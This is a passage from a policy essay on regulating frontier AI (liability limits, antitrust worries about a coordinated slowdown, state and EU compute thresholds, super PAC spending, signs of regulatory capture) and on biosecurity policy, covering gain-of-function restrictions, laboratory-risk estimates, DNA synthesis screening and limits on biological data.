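Liability works badly for very large harms, since a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue if an AI model killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion builds a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, nearly a year of the world's economic output. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It would save money by refusing a $50 billion precaution that removed the whole risk. A start-up worth $50 million with an equally dangerous model would have an expected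 loss of $500,000.

A government could require developers to buy insurance, but insurers might charge start-ups more than they could afford. Liability therefore works well for harms from things like bad medical advice or a faulty coding tool, but poorly for the catastrophes that longtermists most want to prevent.

### Is an agreed slowdown a cartel?

Sacks said the companies wanted the antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". A cartel usually raises prices, but competitors can also profit by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year on training models, mainly to stop the other from pulling ahead. If both halve their spending and keep their customers, each saves $10 billion whether or not the slowdown makes anyone safer, and the customers wait longer for better products.

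In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that people who think competition itself is harmful should take the argument to Congress.

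Four consumers have now made the accusation in a class action, filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have no leaked emails and rely almost entirely on public statements. Dario Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust exemption. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers argue that these statements show the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, but they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

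The Trump administration similarly called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), which favors more government action on AI, also calls the request a ruse. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, called the policy cartel-like in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026), though he added that coordinating on safety is a very hard problem.

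The companies may not need a broad exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller finds that existing law already leaves them several ways to work together on safety. For instance, sharing a method for catching a deceptive model looks very different under antitrust law from agreeing on a release date. But a company that would slow down only if its rivals did too needs some kind of agreement, so Sacks's advice to slow down alone doesn't help it. Congress could solve this by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

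The economist Alex Tabarrok has remarked that a pause does not look like regulatory capture. Companies that capture a regulator normally restrict their rivals and carry on with their own business, whereas a pause on the most powerful models would stop the leaders first. Everyone behind them could keep working until they reached the same limit, and the leaders would lose their advantage. This is a good reply to the charge that a pause keeps out newcomers, but a weaker reply to the cartel charge, because leaders who are tired of an expensive race may be glad to stop together.

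### Who has to comply

Legislators can protect small companies by exempting them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, both do this. The EU AI Act does it much less.

| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties | Treatment of small companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety plan and risk assessments, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | The safety plan and risk assessments are only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
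| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same computing threshold | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | The main duties begin at the same revenue |
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations, and makers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring | Document the model and respect copyright; above 10^25, also assess and reduce serious risks | No revenue threshold, but lower maximum fines and simpler paperwork |

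If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching these thresholds costs roughly $140 million for 10^26 operations and $14 million for 10^25. Few start-ups can afford the higher threshold, but many well-funded ones can afford the lower. The EU Act also imposes separate duties on small makers of recruitment software, which the American laws don't cover.

For now, the complaint that safety rules hurt Little Tech is mostly wrong about SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A start-up could even gain from them, since its largest rivals have to pay for compliance and it doesn't. The complaint is much stronger against the EU Act, although that law exempts open models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations from some of the paperwork.

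The American thresholds could protect start-ups less as computing gets cheaper. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, training a model with 10^26 operations will cost about $9 million in ten years. The revenue threshold would still exempt most start-ups from the heaviest duties, provided legislators keep it. California will review its definitions every year, so officials can correct a threshold that covers too many companies, but lobbyists will also have a regular chance to seek changes.

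### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows what can happen when a costly rule covers companies of almost every size. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew.

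Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Christian Peukert and colleagues studied a larger group of websites and also found that concentration rose. Almost every supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less and so gained market share.

In a third study, Rebecca Janßen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave, while the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users. The fall in new apps probably matters more, because nobody can predict which new apps will become popular.

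These studies support the claim that fixed costs favour large companies, though the effect on market concentration may not last. They don't show regulatory capture, because a rule can help companies that opposed it, and large American technology companies had lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR.

Opposition from large companies only partly answers Andreessen. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047 in 2024, which is good evidence that they hadn't designed it to suit themselves, but the bill could still have harmed smaller competitors more than it harmed them. Its threshold of $100 million in training costs is the better reason to doubt that it would have.

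### Political spending in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI rules in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

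| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known sources | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna: $25 million from each man and from the couple | Anthropic: $40 million to an affiliated non-profit, half of it barred from use in elections |
| Total raised, by its own count | Over $140 million by April | $80 million by June |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

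The totals come from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The second total leaves out the half of Anthropic's money that the company gave in July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reports that that gift can't be used in elections. The tracker Citation Needed points out that both networks include non-profits that don't have to name their donors, so outsiders can't account for every source.

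The two networks don't divide neatly into small companies and large ones. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president is among the largest donors to the side that claims to protect start-ups. If strict state laws would entrench OpenAI, he is spending a lot to stop laws that would make him richer. Public First depends heavily on money from a company that would have to follow the rules Public First promotes but already meets many of them. Safety campaigners also have some money from other sources. The backers of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives formed in June, include union members and AI safety researchers, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

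The spending achieved little. Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost his primary in New York, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina's Senate race, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculates that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was.

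Lobbying costs much less and may matter more, because lobbyists can influence the details of a bill. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

### Regulation that the laboratories don't write

Some critics of the AI companies reach the opposite conclusion to Sacks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's fear of AI is genuine but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Part of the reason, Karpf argues, is that they would make rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He wants the government to write the rules, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could do more to hold companies liable for harm. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for rejecting regulation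 and also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

A rule can be worth having even if one company already follows it, just as seat belt laws would have been worth passing even if one carmaker had fitted belts first. Karpf's objection to Amodei's outside evaluators is harder to answer. The law requires banks to admit government supervisors, but Anthropic invited its evaluators and could send them away. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and evaluators who work in the same office for a fifth as much may soon apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

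Amodei's later outline for a law would require every leading company to admit evaluators, which addresses the first problem but not pay. A government could go further by charging the companies a fee, choosing the evaluators itself, and barring them for a few years from working for any company they had inspected.

### Signs of capture

Anyone judging a particular rule can look for evidence of this kind:

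| What to check | Suggests capture | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Every developer pays about the same | Duties begin at a high revenue and grow with the danger of the model |
| Entry | Existing companies keep their licences while new ones wait | Anyone who passes a published test may enter |
| Open models | The rule bans them whatever they can do | Open and closed models have to pass the same test |
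| The leaders' own work | They carry on while rivals stop | They have to hold back their own best models |
| Drafting | The text follows one company's proposal | Legislators add duties that the company opposed |
| Enforcement | Inspectors depend on the companies for pay or later jobs | Inspectors are independent and sometimes block a leader's release |
| Results | The largest companies gain market share and nobody finds safety faults | New companies keep arriving and inspectors find faults that developers then fix |

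SB 53 does well on cost, market entry and open models, though its transparency rules don't force anyone to hold back a model. A private agreement among the leading companies looks worse, because they would choose the terms, check one another and save money by slowing down. The companies could make it more credible by publishing the terms, letting outsiders inspect their work and spending the savings on safety research.

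## Restrictions on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Biology's longest fight over restricting research is about gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger properties. Most of these experiments endanger nobody. The dispute is over the few that could make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly, and whether officials can stop those without also stopping a lot of useful work. Regulatory capture is a minor worry here, because no company would come to dominate a market if scientists had to stop altering bird flu.

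### From bird flu to the 2014 pause

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference that his group had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between ferrets. The virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. A US government advisory board recommended against publication because it feared that the details would help someone make a weapon, but both papers came out in 2012.

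In early 2012, flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments that make bird flu more dangerous, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. The pause lasted until January 2013, and new US rules followed a month later, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Twenty-two virologists then announced that they wanted to run similar experiments on another bird flu, H7N9.

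In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories that summer, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause was narrow. It left disease surveillance and vaccine programmes alone, and Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, counted about 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that it might cover. The temporary pause did end, but only after three years, in December 2017, when a framework for reviewing each risky project before funding replaced it.

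### From COVID-19 to a ban

The pandemic revived the argument. Some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that in 2022 the advisory board proposed reviewing more kinds of pathogen, because COVID-19 had done enormous damage despite a low fatality rate. The Biden administration issued a wider policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the policy to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan.

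That policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research and write a stricter policy. NIH's notice, which the University of Maine quotes, ended support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could have seriously harmful consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

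1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent.

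If a project only might lead to one of these, a new independent board must examine it, normally within 90 days. The 2017 framework let the government fund a dangerous experiment if the benefits were large enough, whereas the new board must make sure the experiment is not of the banned kind. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, has defended the board by arguing that agencies should not judge their own projects.

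### What longtermists had to do with it

People with longtermist funding argued for several of these steps, but other causes did more to bring them about.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, who directs a health security centre in Baltimore, supported the 2014 pause. They based their case on deaths among people now alive and didn't mention future generations. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Inglesby's centre $16 million in 2017. The grant helped pay for later advocacy, but it can't be why he supported the pause, because he had taken that position more than two years earlier.

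The clearest link is to the 2024 policy. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022), which Lipsitch and Inglesby co-wrote, called for tighter rules in the United States and abroad. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus when it came out (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), though he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

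The 2025 order owes much more to the dispute over where COVID-19 came from than to longtermism, so critics who blame longtermists for the ban are mostly wrong. The administration that imposed it was publicly attacking effective altruism two months later. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts called it vague. By July 2026 he too was worried. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the ways officials might apply the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

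### How many deaths per laboratory-year?

Lipsitch and Inglesby tried to put a number on the danger of creating a contagious and deadly flu virus. They multiplied three figures.

They estimated the chance of an accidental infection using records from American laboratories licensed to handle the most dangerous pathogens. These laboratories reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, a rate of about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In models of how flu spreads, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying these probabilities gives each laboratory roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing one.

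They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of people, as past flu pandemics had, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. For a world population of seven billion, they estimated between 2 million and 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure looks like a slip, since 1% of 24% of seven billion is about 17 million. Their final estimate, an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, fits 17 million rather than 2 million.

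A second set of records, from NIH's own infectious disease laboratories, suggested that accidents were more common. It showed three infections in about 317 person-years of full-time work, which gives 10,000 to 10 million expected deaths per person-year.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that these calculations ignored the precautions in the laboratories that do this work. He estimated that a worker at his own facility, where ten people had access, would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years.

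The two sides' highest estimates of the chance of an escape differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks down this difference.

| What Fouchier changes | Cut in the risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, of which there were none, and treats none as "fewer than one" | 4 times | Accident reports |
| Counts ten workers instead of the average of 34 per laboratory | 3.4 times | Accident reports |
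| Allows for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times | His assumption |
| Allows for vaccinated staff | 3 times | Studies of ordinary flu vaccine |
| Allows for antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times | Studies of flu patients |
| Assumes that a vaccinated, treated worker gives off less virus | 100 times | His assumption, based on flu studies |
| Allows for quarantine, which cuts a worker's contacts from about 100 to one | 100 times | His centre's rules |
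| Assumes that a virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well between people | 2 times | His assumption, based on ferret studies |

Fouchier is right that precautions matter, since a careful laboratory must be safer than an average one. Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed several reasons why their figures might be too high, including vaccination and better containment, but they didn't adjust for them.

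Some of the cuts are much too large, however. In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that even if nobody has seen an accident, the true rate could be as high as three divided by the number of years observed. Here that is 0.15% a year, not much less than the 0.2% they started with. They add that workers have caught infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories everywhere tend to under-report accidents.

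Multiplying the risk reductions together also assumes that the precautions fail independently. Antiviral drugs and quarantine, which Fouchier counts together as a 500-fold reduction, both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, they would reduce the risk only about tenfold, because nearly all the remaining risk would come from workers who didn't know they were infected.

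Even after that correction, the estimated risk is very small, at once in more than 600 million years. A better reason for doubt is that the calculation may be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier has overlooked something and that, if he has, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is right, a 0.01% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. The overall risk would then be at least one in a million per laboratory-year, about 30,000 times his original figure.

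He also considers the assumed death toll unrealistic. Mild cases of H5N1 often go unrecorded, so the virus probably kills far fewer than 60% of the people it infects, and ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. These are good reasons to doubt the top of the range, but not the bottom, which already assumes a 1% fatality rate.

Both sides had taken a position before the exchange. Fouchier disclosed that he was paid to do these experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had campaigned against them. During the pause, the government commissioned a separate assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance that an accident in this research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. If ten laboratories did the work, the risk from each would be 0.0002% to 0.01% a year. That range is mostly below Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but even its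 low end is tens of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's estimate.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, whose costs Thorstad reworked, doubles the Gryphon report's risk estimate to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that only a quarter of the research is American. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of such a pandemic somewhere in the world each year. The Gryphon report put the expected deaths from an escaped flu virus at between 4 million and 80 million, so the average toll would be between 640 and 640,000 deaths a year.

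A longtermist would also count the risk of extinction. If one such pandemic in 10,000 ended humanity, the yearly risk of extinction would be between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million, which is enormous to someone who expects a billion-year future. But a government can take several hundred expected deaths a year seriously without counting future people. To weigh those deaths against the benefits, it also has to know what the experiments achieve.

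### Would safer research do as well?

Supporters say that knowing which genetic changes make a bird flu virus contagious in mammals has two main practical benefits: scientists can watch for those changes in wild birds and on farms, and health agencies can then decide which strains deserve a vaccine before any pandemic starts. Fouchier cites papers by flu specialists, some at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that describe using the results this way.

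He also points out that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. This gives the defenders a stronger argument than they usually make. If the next natural pandemic would kill 17 million people, the results of a laboratory-year would have to reduce that toll by about 0.012% to offset the 2,000 deaths expected at the low estimate, or by 8% to offset the 1.4 million expected at the high estimate.

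Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt that the results have reduced it at all. The same genetic change can have different effects in different flu strains. Changes identified in the two famous H5N1 experiments don't reliably have the same effects even in other H5N1 viruses. A supposed warning sign found in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus made it neither deadlier nor more contagious. Nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began. The fact that analysts consult lists of worrying changes doesn't show that the lists improve their predictions.

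Another claimed benefit is proof that H5N1 could become contagious in mammals, which some experts had doubted. Lipsitch and Inglesby concede that only the experiment could prove this definitively. But they saw no sign that the proof had changed anyone's preparations, and several countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine.

Doubts about ferret studies weaken the arguments on both sides. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* notes that scientists have questioned how accurately these studies predict the spread of a virus among people. If they predict it badly, the altered viruses are less dangerous than Lipsitch and Inglesby feared, but they are also less useful as a guide to which wild viruses to worry about. Fouchier relies on the difference between ferrets and people to argue that the risk is low, and says the experiments still teach scientists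 how viruses travel through the air. That is a reasonable defence of basic research, but it is harder to reconcile with a promise of better surveillance.

The main reply from supporters of restrictions is that the money could be spent on other work. Lipsitch and Inglesby compare two research programmes with the same budget, one that includes the dangerous experiments and one that spends that money on other flu research, surveillance and vaccines. In this comparison, the experiments are justified only if their benefits exceed those of the work they displace by more than the extra risk. The possibility of unexpected discoveries doesn't favour the experiments, because the other research might produce them too. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) derives a similar rule from the Nuremberg Code, the post-war statement of research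 ethics. Under that rule, an experiment that risks human life must offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that safer methods can't achieve.

Scientists can answer many of the same questions by comparing viruses from past outbreaks, or by studying single viral proteins that can't infect anyone. A vaccine that worked against many strains would also make it less important to predict which one comes next. These safer methods are not a complete substitute, because they don't show for certain whether a whole virus can spread between mammals. The case for restricting the most dangerous flu experiments is still fairly strong, because knowing this for certain has had little practical value and the possible harm is very large. That case applies to only a handful of projects, and virologists' best objections are about how restrictions would affect all the others.

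### What virologists object to

More than 150 virologists signed *Virology under the Microscope* (2023), by Felicia Goodrum and colleagues. They complained that a small but vocal group had mixed up reasonable questions about safety with the unsettled question of where COVID-19 came from. They explained that scientists routinely use gain-of-function methods, including in work that leads to vaccines and treatments, and described the existing layers of American oversight. They feared that badly informed rules would hold back research the world needs.

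Their complaint about the term "gain of function" is sound, and their opponents share it. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in 2014 that the phrase was too broad and could mislead. They wanted to restrict only the creation of new microbes that would probably be both dangerous to people and contagious between them.

The 2026 policy goes much further. It covers any microbe that can harm a living thing or spoil food, including bread mould. Its list of seven outcomes includes changing which species or tissues a microbe infects. But Fouchier points out that virologists have long adapted viruses to animals or cells in ways that made them weaker in people. They made the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines this way.

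Such work is banned only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", so the ban's scope depends mostly on how officials read that phrase. The policy says that it does not prohibit essential medical products, and a footnote calls for weighing the benefits of research that contributes to them. But the main text forbids funding for anything that fits the definition. A scientist who wants to study how a virus evades a vaccine, to design a better one, can't easily tell which passage officials will apply.

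Researchers who fail to recognise and report that their work has unexpectedly become dangerous may lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and their universities face the same penalty. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, objects that scientists do experiments because they don't know what will happen. Strict penalties for surprises give them a reason to avoid whole subjects, even ones the policy allows.

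The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Better facilities would help with accidents, but they wouldn't stop someone from using published results to make a weapon.

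Virologists also warn that researchers will leave the field or the country. That is plausible, since few young scientists would choose a subject in which one misjudgement could leave them without funding for five years. But it is still mostly a prediction. A count of laboratories that have closed, moved or changed subject would be good evidence.

### The forty suspended projects

The 2025 order gave the critics their best evidence. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so scientists don't normally regard it as a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, and didn't use pathogens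 directly. NIH later suspended at least several more projects.

The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus and affected about 18 projects. If about 20 of the 40 projects in 2025 were on tuberculosis, at least half of them would probably have fallen outside the definition Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed. Some tuberculosis work may deserve a closer look, for example if it could produce bacteria that no drug can treat. A review could have checked for that without stopping the research for more than a year.

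The number of deaths caused by the suspensions is hard to estimate, because nobody can list the findings that the stopped projects would have produced, and most single projects change medical practice little or not at all. But tuberculosis kills so many people that if the suspensions caused a one-year delay in an advance that would prevent 1% of those deaths, more than 10,000 people would die as a result. Stopping most of this work probably did not make a pandemic less likely.

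NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects on hold until the agency's detailed guidance and the new review board are in place. The board was due by October 2026. The deadlines for guidance are mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027, so the suspension could last well into its second year.

### Research the ban doesn't reach

The policy delays tuberculosis research but leaves much of the most dangerous work legal, because it controls only federal money. A company or foundation with no federal funding can still pay for an experiment on the banned list, and the policy only encourages it to adopt similar safeguards. Universities that take federal money for other biology have to report such work each year, but the government would need a new law to stop the experiments.

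Foreign laboratories can also continue the experiments with other funding. If a quarter of the relevant research is American, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, even a perfectly enforced domestic ban would leave three-quarters of the risk in place. The ban does reach somewhat further, because the United States pays for research abroad. Fouchier's work in Rotterdam had American funding, and American inspectors visited his laboratory every three years under rules for overseas laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. If a laboratory like his replaced its American funding, it could continue the experiments, and the United States might lose its right to inspect the laboratory.

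## Limits on DNA synthesis, biological data and mirror organisms

Many laboratories that American funding rules don't cover order synthetic DNA from the same few companies, so some biosecurity researchers want suppliers to check DNA orders. Others want to limit the data and AI models that could help someone make a pathogen, and many biologists oppose building bacteria out of mirror-image molecules.

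### Checking DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. Nearly all customers want it for ordinary work, such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. But in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) recall that in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not properly vetted the buyer.

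To screen an order, a DNA supplier first uses software to compare the requested DNA with sequences from dangerous organisms. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Some suppliers have done this voluntarily since the late 2000s. In 2024 the White House told scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. The 2025 order that paused some pathogen experiments also gave officials 90 days to replace the 2024 framework. They finished 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

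NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the replacement policy. Suppliers used to vouch for their own screening, but now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the systems they use. Suppliers must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved system hasn't authorised. A scientist who buys from an unapproved supplier can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

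Like the ban on pathogen experiments, it applies only to people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. S. 3741, a bill by the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers. A similar House bill, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

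Such a law would also have more effect abroad than the ban on experiments does. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep selling to them. Mehta and Hopkins think this could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide.

Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. Leaders of several AI companies back it, as WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026) reports, and so do the DNA companies Twist and Ginkgo. The think tank AEI, which opposed California's SB 1047, argues for it in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The foundation Sentinel Bio funds work on it, and its goals for 2030 include keeping DNA cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers (Monrad and colleagues, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*,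 2026).

Suppliers that screen orders have a commercial reason to want a law requiring it, because they now pay for screening while their rivals don't, and they may lose customers who want faster delivery. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour screening, warn that a law could entrench large suppliers. They propose that NIST publish clear standards and that small suppliers hire outside screening companies instead of building their own systems.

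### What screening costs

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites British estimates that, for gene-length orders, screening the sequence adds about £0.10 to the average order and checking the customer adds £0.95. A gene of 1,000 DNA letters costs very roughly $100, so the two checks would add between 1% and 2% to the price.

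The average understates the burden on scientists who work with pathogens, because checking a customer whose order has been flagged costs about £73. Almost all flagged orders are legitimate, since hardly anyone orders DNA to hurt people. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders, the software flags 1% of them, and one of those flagged comes from a would-be attacker. Staff would have to check 10,000 customers and delay 9,999 honest ones. The checks would cost £730,000, which is small compared with the cost of even a minor epidemic. But a vaccine laboratory that orders pathogen genes every week might face a delay every week.

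Better software could reduce the burden of screening customers. Acelas and colleagues gave five AI models and two human experts the same 41 customer profiles. The best model judged 90.2% of them correctly and the experts 89.0%, while the cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, including a human's final decision. The experts were two of the paper's authors, and one of them builds screening software for a living, so an independent trial would be useful.

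Other objections are that the rules are too weak or that the money should go elsewhere. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays several from a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks some of it is worded vaguely enough for a determined person to evade, and expects it to create much more work for biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part in time. Gigi Gronvall, who also criticised the penalties for pathogen research, points out that scientists can alter organisms without ordering DNA and that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use. She supports screening but wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

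These are good reasons not to rely on screening alone, but it is still worth keeping because it adds little to the price of research and makes an attack at least somewhat harder.

### Limits on data

Some proposals would intervene before anyone orders synthetic DNA. In a February 2026 article in *Science*, Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed sorting biological data into security levels, much as laboratories have safety levels. Most data would stay open, but only vetted scientists could use the small part that would most help an AI model predict or design dangerous traits in a virus. The Johns Hopkins centre where Pannu works, directed by Thomas Inglesby, has had longtermist funding.

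Some developers already leave data out of training voluntarily. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants when it trained its genetic model Evo 2. The model is therefore worse at analysing those viruses, which also makes it less useful to scientists who want to design vaccines against them.

The main objection is that open data saves lives in an outbreak. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Pannu and colleagues would leave most genomes open, so their proposal would probably not have blocked the coronavirus genome. But during an outbreak nobody knows which data will matter, and even a week of vetting could lead to more deaths. A workable rule would need a fast exemption for emergencies.

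### How much AI helps novices

The argument for limiting AI models relies partly on the claim that AI could let untrained people make a biological weapon. Researchers have tested parts of this claim with harmless substitutes, and the results of computer work differ sharply from those of laboratory work.

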